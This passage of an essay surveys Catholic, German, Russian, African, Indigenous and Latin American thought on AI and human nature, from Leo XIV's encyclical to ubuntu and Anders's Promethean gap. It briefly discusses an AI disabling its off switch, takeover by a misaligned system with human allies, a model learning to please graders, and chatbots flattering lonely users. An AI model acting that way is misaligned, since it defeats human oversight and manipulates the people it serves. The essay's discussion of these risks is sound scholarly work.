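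### Babel and the walls of Jerusalem

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, one of the most authoritative letters a pope can write. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent humanity") on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, a letter about factory workers that began modern Catholic social teaching.

Leo uses Babel to represent a few people building for power, and Jerusalem to represent many people building for a common good. In the Bible, the people of Babel, who share one language, build a tower to reach heaven, and God scatters them. In Jerusalem, Nehemiah gets discouraged people to rebuild the ruined city walls, with each family repairing its own stretch. In his address at the *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo recalled learning from the 2017 floods in northern Peru,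 where he worked for years, that rebuilding also means repairing the ties between people.

Leo attributes what goes wrong at Babel to the "technocratic paradigm". First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?* explains this as Francis's term for letting efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions. Ellul and Heidegger described something similar, but Heidegger thought nobody could simply decide to see the world differently, whereas the popes treat the paradigm as a fault people can recognise and give up.

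Leo also writes that technology is never neutral. ITIF's *AI Is Not Another Tower of Babel* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, replies that AI is like a hammer, which can build a home or serve as a weapon. But suppose a hospital buys a program that allocates intensive-care beds by how many years each patient is likely to keep working. The staff use it as its makers intended, and retired patients always come last. Unlike a hammer, the program had a judgment about what makes a life valuable built into it before anyone switched it on.

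ITIF can answer that people chose the ranking and should take the blame. The Vatican agrees, since it holds that only humans are moral agents. But ITIF wants rules based on measurable harms, while the Vatican also wants to examine the idea of a human being that went into the design. Rowlands (2026), a theologian who spoke at the launch of the encyclical, said it isn't neutral either.

For the same reason, Leo does not think aligning AI to human values is enough. He fears that whoever controls the systems will build in their own morality, which everyone else will live under without noticing. He wants open debate about these values and politics strong enough to slow development.

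### Limits that people should keep

The Vatican distinguishes two movements that want to change human beings. Transhumanists hope to overcome biological limits with technology. Posthumanists expect the change to go so far that the result may no longer be human. The Vatican objects that both treat the body as an obstacle rather than as part of who a person is. Leo adds that people grow through their limits and weaknesses and should not regard them as errors to correct.

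The Vatican's *Quo vadis, humanitas* (2026), from its International Theological Commission, describes personal identity as a task as well as a gift, so people should not simply stay as they are. Each person has to become someone, starting from the body they were given. But it is hard to say where becoming someone ends and redesign begins. The Church welcomes medicine, and some medicine does more than restore what illness has taken. A vaccine, for example, gives a healthy child a defence that no child has by nature. If that is acceptable, going beyond repair is not enough reason to object to a drug that gave everyone an excellent memory.

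Some Christians welcome such improvements. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, an essay from a Christian transhumanist newsletter, expresses hope that technology will serve human flourishing. It also shares much of Leo's concern, and expresses more fear of AI than the encyclical does. It calls AI development increasingly reckless, partly because AI might evolve beyond human control.

### Work after machines can do it

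A good deal of Catholic teaching on AI is about jobs. *Antiqua et Nova* warns that AI often makes workers keep pace with machines and can take away their skills. It adds that human labour may lose its economic value as AI improves, and that a society that cares only about efficiency will conclude that "the cost of humanity must be cut". The note therefore opposes technical progress that increasingly replaces human work. Leo proposes retraining and new kinds of taxation, among other measures.

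Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) objects that retraining works for small-scale unemployment but not for job losses on the scale AI companies hope to achieve. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the more basic objection that automation has driven two centuries of growth, and that Leo should have explained why society ought to remain organised around wage labour if machines could free people from it.

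John Paul II gave part of an answer in an older encyclical, *Laborem Exercens* (1981), where he argued that the value of work comes first from the person who does it and only then from the product. By that standard, a parent looking after a baby and a retired carpenter mending his neighbours' chairs are both working, so work could continue even if wages ended. But the neighbours bring the carpenter their chairs because they need him to mend them. Once a machine did it better and for free, they would be bringing him the chairs out of kindness. An income from the state would not make up for no longer being needed, and the encyclical's practical proposals don't address that loss.

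### The launch with Anthropic and the missing superintelligence

Leo presented the encyclical in person on 25 May 2026, which no pope had done before, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2026). Chris Olah, an atheist who co-founded Anthropic and studies what happens inside AI models, sat among the cardinals and theologians. In his speech, published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he began by admitting that every leading AI company, including his own, works under commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, as can pride and ambition. He asked for critics whom those pressures could not sway. The request is fair, though a company can easily invite criticism that it remains free to ignore.

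Olah said that no mechanism exists for sharing the gains of AI with poor countries. He also said that his team keeps finding internal states in the models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he doesn't know what this means. Leo is more certain, writing in the encyclical that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain and do not understand what they produce. The two statements are compatible, because a state could work like grief without anyone feeling it. But if outward function is no evidence of feeling, it is hard to see what entitles Leo to more certainty than Olah.

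Readers disagreed about how alarming the encyclical was. The Catholic Herald (2026) reports that the *New York Times* found it "disappointingly mild", while *Forbes* read it in almost apocalyptic terms. Häggström adds that large parts of the text were very likely written with AI, probably Claude. This is awkward for a letter about what people should not hand over to machines, but it doesn't affect whether the arguments are sound.

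The most serious criticism is that the encyclical never mentions superintelligence or the possibility that a misaligned system could take control. Sixteen months earlier, *Antiqua et Nova* had noted that people may become less able to control increasingly independent systems. It also said that the existential risk some researchers describe "demands serious attention", though it treated misuse by malicious people as more pressing. Transformer says the encyclical looks soft by comparison.

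Häggström suspects that Leo omitted the danger because he denies that machines have real intelligence. If so, Leo drew the wrong conclusion, because a system that understands nothing in his sense could still disable its off switch. *Antiqua et Nova* denies that machines think but still takes existential risk seriously, so the two positions are compatible.

Leo also accepts much of what the misalignment argument requires. He writes that developers cultivate AI systems more than they build them, and that nobody, not even the developers, fully understands how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares start from nearly the same observation. Leo does not take the reasonable next step of asking what goals might grow in such a system. Encyclicals are meant to be read for centuries, which might excuse him from making forecasts, but his passages on water use and data sovereignty may date just as quickly.

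### Habermas on being the author of one's life

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a secular version of the argument in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). Writing about genes rather than AI, he imagined parents who choose some of their child's traits before birth, and asked how the child would later think about having been designed.

For Habermas, people who take responsibility for their actions assume that their lives are their own and that they are one another's equals. He thinks these assumptions depend partly on a fact people rarely notice, that nobody else chose the traits they were born with. Someone who learns that their parents selected their talents may no longer feel that they are the sole author of their life, and they can never be on equal terms with the parents who designed them.

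Parents also shape children after birth, often against the child's wishes, but Habermas argues that a teenager can answer back. A girl whose parents pushed her towards the violin can understand their reasons, reject them and take up football, but she cannot undo genetic changes her parents chose in the same way. He makes an exception for changes that prevent severe disease, because parents can safely assume that the child would have agreed.

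Michael Sandel, an American philosopher who also opposes designing children, replied that no child chooses their own genes, whether they come from chance or a laboratory. Habermas can answer that he objects to another person planning a child's traits, not to chance. But a child given a gene that helps with music could still enjoy the talent or ignore it. Habermas's argument then depends on a prediction about how designed people will feel. The first gene-edited children, twins born in China in 2018 after a scientist tried to make them resistant to HIV, are still too young for anyone to check that prediction.

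Very little of this applies directly to an AI tutor. Suppose a company gives a three-year-old a talking companion that rewards curiosity and discourages anger, and she uses it every day until she is sixteen. The companion hasn't changed her genes. She can switch it off, read about how it works and try to undo its influence, so by Habermas's own test it counts as upbringing.

His worry about unequal relations does carry over, and in one respect it becomes stronger. Parents live with the child they shape and have to hear her complaints, but the company's designers will never meet her. She may not know what they intended, and if she cannot find out, she can hardly answer back. The designers can also give the same character to millions of children at once, whereas parents differ from one another.

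Habermas didn't discuss the possibility of AI systems becoming persons, but his argument would fit that case much better, because someone else would have designed them throughout. Olah spoke of choosing a model's character, and alignment means choosing its aims before it can have an opinion about them. Anyone who accepts Habermas's argument and thinks machines could become persons would have to object to alignment or explain why safety justifies it. The Vatican avoids this problem by denying that a machine could be a person.

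### Kutyrev's last kiss and Fyodorov's common task

Vladimir Kutyrev, a philosopher from Nizhny Novgorod, titled his 2015 book on the future of humanity *Последнее целование* ("The last kiss"), after the kiss mourners give the dead at an Orthodox funeral. He argues that people caught up in a technological revolution are making a world out of proportion to their own nature. In his view, the human being is still alive but has become a "tradition". One might compare this to the horse, which people still keep and love but don't plan cities around.

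Kutyrev thinks the artificial is replacing the living everywhere, with virtual surroundings in place of real ones and calculation in place of spiritual life. Because people remain living creatures, he argues, they fall ill in body and mind amid enormous wealth. In his 2017 talk *Отдадим все машинам!.. И себя тоже?* ("Let us give everything to the machines! Ourselves too?"), he considers the promise of an economy that runs without human participation. He suspects that the removal of people won't stop at the economy, and asks whether it may end in life without them.

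Zhao fears a machine that learns to reflect on itself, whereas Kutyrev, in a 2013 article, describes AI as thinking that has lost reflection, consciousness and mental images, and fears a world that runs on it. His remedy is a way of thinking that keeps the Earth and the human being as its measure, and he wants philosophers to train people who can steer between the two worlds. He doesn't explain how these people would prevail against companies and states that gain from automation.

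The abstract of *Восстание техноидов* ("Revolt of the technoids", 2015), an interview with Kutyrev, concedes that he is alarmist but points to his many examples from culture. These can support his claim that people feel ill at ease in an artificial world, but they can't show that whatever is natural is good for people, since smallpox was also natural.

Russia also has one of the oldest plans for abolishing death by technical means. Nikolai Fyodorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's "common task" was to use science to bring every dead ancestor back to life. He was a devout Orthodox Christian and considered this a duty that children owe their parents. He expected the resurrected to need other planets to live on. In 2011 the businessman Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative. It planned to move a living brain into an artificial body by 2025, which nobody has done,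 and a whole personality into an artificial brain by 2035.

Fyodorov's and Itskov's plans are both meant to let people live for ever, but Fyodorov wanted to bring the same people back in their bodies, while Itskov would keep the personality and replace everything else. If a person is a unity of body and soul, as the Vatican holds, Itskov's transfer would produce a copy of someone who had died. Fyodorov's plan would at least bring back people with bodies, although Christians usually leave resurrection to God.

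Other Russian philosophers take positions between Kutyrev and Itskov. In a dialogue with Kutyrev, *Человек-PRO. Версии «расширенного» человека* ("Human-PRO: versions of the 'extended' human", 2021), Yuri Reznik rejects merging with machines but expects people to improve their bodies gently, organ by organ. Tikhonova (2021) connects transhumanism with attempts to revive the modern faith in human reason. Medushevsky (2024) asks whether posthumanism is a scientific theory, a social utopia or a new ideology of domination. This question is useful because it raises the issue of who would control the improvements, which Kutyrev's contrast between the living and the artificial leaves out.

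*Antiqua et Nova* also cites a Russian, Nikolai Berdyaev, whom the Soviet government expelled in 1922, for the view that it is beneath human dignity to blame machines for human problems. Kutyrev often writes as if technology had taken control of people, whereas Berdyaev and the Vatican hold people responsible for what they do with it.

### Whether there is one human nature

All these writers need some account of what should last, and biology doesn't provide one. Species change, and their members vary. Descent from other humans is the only trait that belongs to every human being and to nothing else.

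Tools have also shaped human bodies. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking gave our ancestors smaller teeth and shorter guts, which would mean people now depend on fire by nature. Most adults once couldn't digest milk, and many can today because their ancestors kept cattle. Stiegler went further and held that without tools there would be no human knowledge to lose. If people have always remade themselves with technology, it is unclear why AI should be what makes them stop being human.

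But something can change continuously and still end. Latin turned into Italian over centuries, and parents and children could always understand each other. Manx died out because parents raised their children in another language. The comparison suggests asking how a change happens rather than looking for a fixed essence. People who learn to live with new tools and pass on what they value, in an altered form, resemble the speakers of Latin, while a society whose children learn chiefly from machines, and value what the machines' makers value, is closer to the speakers of Manx.

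In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a test for people who oppose changing human traits. Anyone who thinks increasing a trait would be bad should say whether reducing it would be good. If they think neither would be an improvement, they should explain why the present level is best. Suppose someone finds a lifespan of 150 years inhuman. Hardly anyone wants to return to the life expectancy of France in 1900, which was less than 50 years, so that person needs to explain why the best lifespan is near today's 83.

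Lifespan is an easy case for Bostrom and Ord. Habermas's objection passes their test because he objects to one person deciding for another, whatever level is chosen. Leo's defence of limits does less well. If weakness helps people grow, one could ask whether slightly more weakness would help them grow more. He might reply that people can't tell in advance which limits they need, and that this is a reason to remove limits slowly.

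Cruelty is a harder case for the Church. At the launch, Cardinal Fernandez (2026) explained why the encyclical calls humanity magnificent even though people kill children in illegal wars and keep others in slavery. If a treatment could make people less cruel, preserving human nature would seem a poor reason to refuse it. The Catholic answer is that hearts should change through a relationship with God, which a person enters freely. This explains why the Church would not force the treatment on anyone, but not why an adult should not choose it.

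### Success or loss

A future without human beings could count as a success under Bostrom's definition of existential risk. People might, for example, freely change themselves over several centuries until their descendants live for 500 years, think far better than we do and never feel grief. Bostrom could welcome these descendants, but Kutyrev would see the end of humanity. If parents had designed their children along the way, Habermas would see that as the harm, however happy the descendants were.

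Such people would not complain, but Bostrom can't conclude from this that there is no loss. If humanity died out painlessly tomorrow, nobody would be left to complain either, and he would still count it as an enormous loss because of the lives that would never exist. He and Kutyrev both think there can be a loss without a victim, but they disagree about what is worth keeping.

Gradual change makes it harder to say who should judge. Suppose that each generation keeps 95% of what the previous one valued. After *n* generations, the share of the original values that remains is

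0.95ⁿ,

which falls below half after 14 generations and to 36% after 20, or about 500 years. No generation sees its children lose more than a twentieth. The figure is invented, but a devout European of 1526 might well judge that their descendants had lost most of what mattered, and few of those descendants would agree. Either they are wrong, or a large change in values can be acceptable to the people it produces without being a catastrophe.

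A change that people work out among themselves differs from one that somebody imposes on them, but nobody can tell from the outcome alone which one happened. Contented people who want only what machines can give might have come to want only that through long reflection, or because a company trained their great-grandparents to want it.

Whether some cases count as catastrophes depends on consciousness. If Itskov's artificial brains behaved like their owners but felt nothing, even Bostrom would call the result a catastrophe, since a rich civilisation with nobody to enjoy it is one of his examples of failure. He might call the same project a triumph if the brains did feel. Nobody knows how to test whether they would, and a mistake could be permanent.

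Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people may be deeply confused about what is valuable, and that they should therefore preserve and improve their ability to recognise it. The Catholic and German arguments are relevant to him, even if he rejects their view of the person, because a population that had lost the habit of judging for itself could no longer tell a good posthuman future from a bad one. Bostrom and Leo could agree on going slowly, but not on a permanent ban on becoming posthuman.

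## Conquest and broken relations: African, Indigenous and Latin American arguments

Bostrom, Leo XIV and Kutyrev disagree about what humanity should become, but all three treat it as one group with one future. Several African, Indigenous and Latin American writers doubt that such a group exists. Some point out that their peoples have already lived through the end of a world, and that other people profited from it. Others hold that people are persons only through their relationships with others, so AI can harm them by weakening those relationships.

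### Worlds that have already ended

Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher from the United States, objects to stories that present climate change as a horror still to come. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), he argues that Indigenous peoples have already experienced most of what these stories predict, including collapsing ecosystems, economic ruin and forced relocation. In the nineteenth century many Potawatomi had to leave the Great Lakes for Kansas and Oklahoma, where the climate was different and they lost many of the plants and animals they had lived with.

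The Anishinaabe peoples, who include the Potawatomi, have a history of migration and changed their political institutions with the seasons, and Whyte doesn't claim that their life before conquest was stable. He thinks their ancestors would see the present as a dystopia mainly because their descendants can decide so little together. People who make the misalignment argument warn that everyone may lose the power to shape their own future. Other people have already taken much of that power from Whyte's people.

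Ailton Krenak, a Brazilian Indigenous leader, asks who counts as part of humanity. In *Ideias para adiar o fim do mundo* (2021) ("Ideas to postpone the end of the world"), which grew out of a 2019 lecture in Lisbon, he describes humanity as a club. Europeans justified conquest as a way to bring benighted peoples into the light, and made war on the peoples of Brazil to turn them into members. Those who still hold on to the land, such as Indigenous peoples and the descendants of escaped slaves, form what he ironically calls a "sub-humanity".

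Krenak also insists that particular actors are responsible for catastrophes. He says the companies that devour forests and rivers have names, addresses and bank accounts, and are no mythical monster. In November 2015 a dam holding mining waste collapsed in Minas Gerais, killing 19 people and covering some 600 kilometres of the Doce River in toxic mud. His people call the river Watu, their grandfather, and he refuses to call the collapse an accident. A joint venture of the mining companies Vale and BHP owned the dam, and in November 2025 the High Court in London found BHP liable.

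Two other Brazilians, the philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, describe two ways for a world to end. *Is There Any World to Come?* (2015), an excerpt from their book *The Ends of the World*, contrasts a "world without us", in which humans die out, with an "us without world", in which some form of humanity survives but has lost its surroundings. The Potawatomi removals and the ruined river are closer to the second.

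Whyte was writing about climate change and Krenak about mining and development; other people apply their arguments to AI. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro do mention the singularity, which they call a myth and compare with Amazonian myths in which nearly everything was once human. In these, some of the first people turned into animals, plants, rivers and stars, and people today have to keep the resulting world stable. In the singularity story, people instead change faster, from the animals they were into "the machines we will be".

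Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, goes further and claims that many non-Western traditions expect powerful new beings to arrive without endangering humanity. He hopes this can make the debate about AI less anxious. But the claim is too sweeping. In Danowski and Viveiros de Castro's account, Amazonian peoples regard beings that were once human as dangerous and rely on shamans to deal with them. The Americas also have a well-documented case of powerful newcomers causing catastrophe, since about 50 million Indigenous people died after 1492, by an estimate that Whyte quotes.

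Rationalist writers have used the same history. In a 2020 essay on LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that Cortés and Pizarro overthrew large empires with small forces, so an AI system might not need an overwhelming advantage to take over. Disease and local allies greatly helped the conquerors, which makes the comparison less exact, though an AI system might also find human allies.

Surviving one catastrophe is no evidence that anyone will survive the next. When people asked Krenak in 2018 how Indigenous Brazilians would cope with the country's new political situation, he answered that they had been resisting for 500 years and that he was worried about the whites. His joke depends on Indigenous peoples having survived, and about 250 still live in Brazil. Whyte judges present actions partly by imagining what ancestors and descendants would say about them, which requires descendants, so by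 both thinkers' standards extinction would be worse than conquest.

### A person through other people

*Umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, a Zulu saying, means that a person is a person through other persons. It sums up ubuntu, an ethical outlook from southern Africa that the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi applied to AI in a 2020 paper. His abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, and a *Research summary* by Wright (2020) give the argument in roughly these steps:

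1. Western philosophers made reason the mark of a person.
2. Powerful people used that standard to deny full personhood to women and to colonised peoples.
3. AI developers took over the ideal of the rational individual and trained their systems on data from the unequal societies it had helped to shape. Because machines seem rational, people overlook the discrimination they repeat.
4. Under ubuntu, by contrast, people become persons by serving their community. They can lose that standing by harming social progress, social harmony or human dignity, and can regain it.
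5. Systems that watch people and treat them as separate data points cut them off from their community, which weakens both.
6. Governments should therefore judge AI by what it does to relationships as well as to individuals.

A case from Chicago illustrates the fifth step. In 2013 police visited Robert McDaniel and told him that an algorithm had identified him as likely to be involved in a shooting. By his account, the visits made neighbours suspect that he was an informer, and he was later shot twice. Reviewing the algorithm's accuracy would not have revealed this harm, because it came from the prediction's effect on his standing among people he knew.

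The fourth step is riskier because it allows a person to lose personhood, whereas the Vatican holds that nobody can lose their dignity. A community may be wrong about who has harmed it, and might decide, for instance, that a gay son disturbs its harmony. Mhlambi can reply that human dignity is one of his three standards and protects the son. But then dignity has to protect him against his relations, so relations can't be the whole of personhood.

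Wright's summary also allows a machine to be a person if it serves its community. Naidoo (2026) is more doubtful in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, describing chatbots as machines that simulate human social life but don't share in it.

Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, questions whether ubuntu can guide anyone who designs or regulates AI. Writers who list its values name solidarity, harmony and consensus, which are hardly unique to Africa, and nobody has explained how to turn ubuntu into software. Ubuntu also isn't the ethics of the whole continent. South Africa mentioned it in its interim constitution but left it out of the final one. Yilma also read the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, and found similar ideas only in Benin's, which doesn't use the word.

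The strategies are weak evidence of what people value because the Mauritian drafters, for example, mainly benchmarked against Western countries. A vague principle can also help decide a case. Several judges appealed to ubuntu when South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995. But Yilma is right that a designer needs something more definite than the saying.

### Birhane on algorithmic colonisation

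Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist based in Dublin, argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that technology companies seek the kind of control that colonial states took by force. They gain it by running digital infrastructure and offering to solve social problems. One of her examples is Facebook's project to map where people live across Africa, which in her view made a foreign company an authority on basic facts about the continent.

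The work behind ChatGPT is a well-documented example of the labour side. In January 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to have workers in Kenya label passages of text, many of which described child abuse, torture or suicide. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. Under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, or 11% to 16% of that rate.

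Workers told *Time* that they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and some described lasting distress. Sama disputed this, saying that the figure was 70 passages, that pay was up to $3.74 an hour, and that the $12.50 also covered buildings, managers and benefits. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, and some workers lost their jobs.

Birhane's main concern is who makes the decisions and who keeps the gains. "Colonisation" partly fits on both counts, because the workers had no say over the product and no share in a company that became worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It is still a strong word for a contract that people could refuse, especially as a receptionist's minimum wage in Nairobi was about $1.52 an hour. The case is also awkward for AI safety, because the filter was a safety measure that protected users from disturbing text by having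 Kenyans read it first.

In an interview for Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022), Mhlambi compares this kind of arrangement to the economies that African countries inherited at independence, in which they exported raw materials and bought back finished goods. He doesn't think better data would help much, because engineers and investors elsewhere would still choose which problems AI should solve.

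Mhlambi also cites the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, who sees the treatment of Black people under colonialism as a prototype for how companies and states will treat everyone. In the magazine Electra, Danowski and Viveiros de Castro similarly expect the Earth's future to resemble present-day Brazil, with its inequality and ecological disasters.

Mhlambi's example is fingerprinting, which he traces to South Africa. British officials had developed it as a police method in Bengal before London adopted it in 1901, but Bengal was also a colony, so the example still supports his point. Data work may be following the same path. Kenyans did it for low pay in 2021, and by April 2026 Meta was recording its own American employees to train AI agents. Those employees are well paid, though, and can leave more easily than the Kenyans could.

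### African and Latin American warnings about loss of control

Other writers from the same continents worry about the danger Bostrom describes. African Futures and Innovation, a forecasting programme at the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria, admits that its worst scenario for 2050 paid too little attention to AI systems outside human control. In *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* (2026), it warns that AI may soon improve itself faster than people can follow, and says nothing is more urgent than making humanity safe.

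The programme calls for the United States and China to agree on controls, and treats how close the two countries are in AI as grounds for hope. Its precedent is nuclear weapons, which the United States used only while no other country had them. Serious arms control followed once the Soviet Union had caught up. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because nuclear deterrence relies on each government being able to decide not to launch, and a government that has lost control of an AI system can't choose to hold that system back.

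In Nairobi, the ILINA Program trains African researchers in AI safety. Its leader, Cecil Abungu, has co-written a paper on why countries in the global South need to care about highly capable AI. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do.

Brazilian philosophers disagree about the singularity. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro call it a myth, but Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and Nythamar de Oliveira treat it as a real possibility in *Singularity and Coordination Problems* (2021). They argue that the main obstacle to managing existential risks is the world's poor coordination, which the Covid-19 pandemic exposed.

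### Whether present harms and future risks compete

Critics often say that extinction warnings draw attention away from people AI is already harming. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harms or as a benefit. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants in all groups worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

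This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that one fear displaces another in a reader's mind. It doesn't show how ministers spend their limited time or how foundations spend their limited money. The researchers also didn't survey anyone in Kenya or Brazil.

People with compatible fears about AI can still propose conflicting remedies. African Futures and Innovation wants to end the release of powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because a closed model has an owner who can switch it off. For Mhlambi, the problem is precisely that an owner in California can switch off a model in Lagos. He praises Masakhane, a network of African researchers that builds its own language technology so that Africans don't have to wait for Google or Microsoft.

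A rule limited to the most powerful models would not affect most of Masakhane's work. It would still make African governments dependent on foreign companies for the strongest systems, unless those governments had some say over the switch.

### Who would survive a takeover

A machine that took the Earth's land and energy for its own purposes would have no reason to treat members of Krenak's club differently from anyone else. In 2025 the campaign group Survival International counted at least 196 peoples who live without regular contact with the outside world. They have never used AI and will not have agreed to the risk, but they would die with everyone else.

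Krenak's argument can therefore support warnings about extinction. A few companies are risking the lives of eight billion people, most of whom they never asked and many of whom will gain little if all goes well. Someone who objects to conquest has good reason to object to this too, even if the people who warn about extinction rarely describe it as conquest.

A disaster short of extinction would affect people very unequally. In the worst scenario from African Futures and Innovation, which involves a series of wars, Africa stops making progress against poverty. A country that imports its fuel and medicines would suffer early if trade broke down. A village that grows its own food might get through a failure of automated supply chains better than Berlin or São Paulo, but it could lose its land to people desperate for food.

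### What designers and regulators would change

Consent is where a relational view changes most in practice. The usual rule is that a company may use someone's data if that person agrees. University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) explains the objection, which is that data about one person also affects others. Suppose a share *q* of the population lets an app read their messages, and everyone corresponds with *n* other people. If those who agree are scattered at random, the share of people whose messages the company can read is

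1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺¹.

With *q* at 5% and *n* at 20, this comes to 66%, so the company can read something from two thirds of the population even though only one person in twenty agreed. Something similar happened in 2023, when hackers broke into about 14,000 accounts at the genetic testing company 23andMe and used a feature that connects relatives to reach information about some 6.9 million people.

A regulator could therefore require the consent of a group as well as of its members. The San peoples of South Africa introduced such a rule in 2017, in a code that asks researchers to submit their plans to the San Council. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected more than 300 hours of recorded speech in ten days and built its own speech recognition system. It keeps the recordings on behalf of the community and has refused to sell them. But a council may not speak for everyone,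 so a member who disagrees with it still needs a way to refuse.

For chatbots, a relational view means testing how they affect relationships between people as well as whether users are satisfied. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues did this in a 2025 trial that followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent the most time with it tended to be lonelier at the end and to socialise less. The researchers didn't control how long each person used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the reverse. A company could find out by randomly limiting some users' time, and a regulator could ask for the result before approving a companion chatbot for children.

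None of this would show a developer what goals a system had picked up in training. A company could train a model to value human relationships, but as with any trained goal, it would be unsure whether the model had learned to value them or to please its graders.

Mhlambi also wants the people whom a system affects to help decide whether and how to build it. In an interview with David Weinberger, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), he said that a process that looks for fairness and consensus is always slow, "but that's fine". Being slow is a disadvantage for a company whose rivals consult nobody. A law that made every developer consult would slow all of them down, which is close to what people who fear an AI takeover have been asking for.

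## How to reason about a catastrophe nobody can picture: Anders, Jonas and Dupuy

A law that slowed every AI developer would need support from voters and ministers who have never seen an AI catastrophe and can hardly picture one. Günther Anders, Hans Jonas and Jean-Pierre Dupuy addressed the same problem with nuclear war and ecological collapse. They focused less on what would cause a disaster than on how people should think about it beforehand. Anders thought people could not feel a danger that large. Jonas wanted them to practise fearing it, and Dupuy wants them to treat the future as if it were already fixed. People who forecast AI risk usually prefer to give a probability.

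### The Promethean gap

Anders (1902–1992) was a German Jewish philosopher who studied under Heidegger, fled the Nazis in 1933 and settled in Vienna in 1950 after 14 years in the United States. He published his main book in 1956. It appeared in English in December 2025 as *The Obsolescence of the Human*, which Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025) announced as the first English translation.

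Anders noticed that people's power to make things has grown enormously since the industrial revolution, while their power to imagine the results, grieve over them or take responsibility for them has barely changed. He called this difference the Promethean gap, after the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire for humans. In *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, Dawsey (2026) lists four forms of the gap: between making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and the machine and the human body.

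A man who is about to hit someone normally pictures the injury, feels some horror and may hold back. The crew of a plane carrying a hydrogen bomb cannot picture a million injuries, so they don't feel that horror and can drop the bomb without being cruel. The engineers, ministers and taxpayers behind the crew are even further from the result. Anders called this inability to picture the harm apocalypse-blindness, and people can have it even when they know all the figures.

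Later experiments support him on this point. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Different groups were told that the money would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, apparently because people pictured one oily bird and based their answer on that.

Yudkowsky discussed the same experiment in a 2008 essay on how people misjudge global risks, so he and Anders largely agree about the gap, but they disagree about the remedy. Yudkowsky wants people to do the multiplication and act on the answer, whatever they feel. Anders thought people who only multiplied would carry on as before, so they had to stretch their feelings to match what they can do. *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"* (Grelz, 2026) translates Anders's name for this ability as "moral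 fantasy". Anders compared the training it would need to the spiritual exercises of Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits.

Anders also proposed that people own only things whose way of acting they could adopt as their own. A chatbot that flatters lonely users to keep them talking would fail this test, since few people would want to treat a friend like that. The test is much less useful for a system with hidden goals, because nobody knows what its way of acting is.

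AI may be even harder to picture than the bomb, since Anders could at least point to Hiroshima. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) notes that AI's capabilities are hard to measure and change extremely fast, so there is no single image to fear.

The gap may explain why some people expect AI to endanger everyone and still work on it, but their behaviour alone is not evidence of a failure of imagination. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). Most people would move out of a house with that chance of collapsing on their children. Researchers who feel the danger keenly may still stay in their jobs because they believe their work reduces it, or because they expect rivals to carry on without them.

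Dawsey, who writes as a Marxist, objects that blaming a weakness shared by all human beings hides the difference between those who decide and those who don't. Anders wrote that it would be absurd to separate a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. He was right that the bomb would kill people of both classes, but very few people ever had a say in building it, and the same is true of the largest AI models.

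According to Bolin's *Unworldliness* (2024), Anders thinks people have always lacked a settled place in the world and had to build one. Unlike Kutyrev and the Vatican, he doesn't defend a fixed human nature. He objects that people now build things they cannot take responsibility for.

### Shame before the machine

Anders noticed a second reaction, which he called Promethean shame. People compare themselves with what they have made and feel ashamed, even when nobody else is watching, that they were born instead of manufactured. They get tired and die, while a machine's parts can be replaced and its design improved.

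The Go champion Lee Sedol seems to have felt something like this shame. He lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even the best human player would face an entity nobody could defeat. Other professionals responded by learning from the machine. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined millions of moves and reported in 2023 that human play had improved after AlphaGo, partly because players tried more new ideas.

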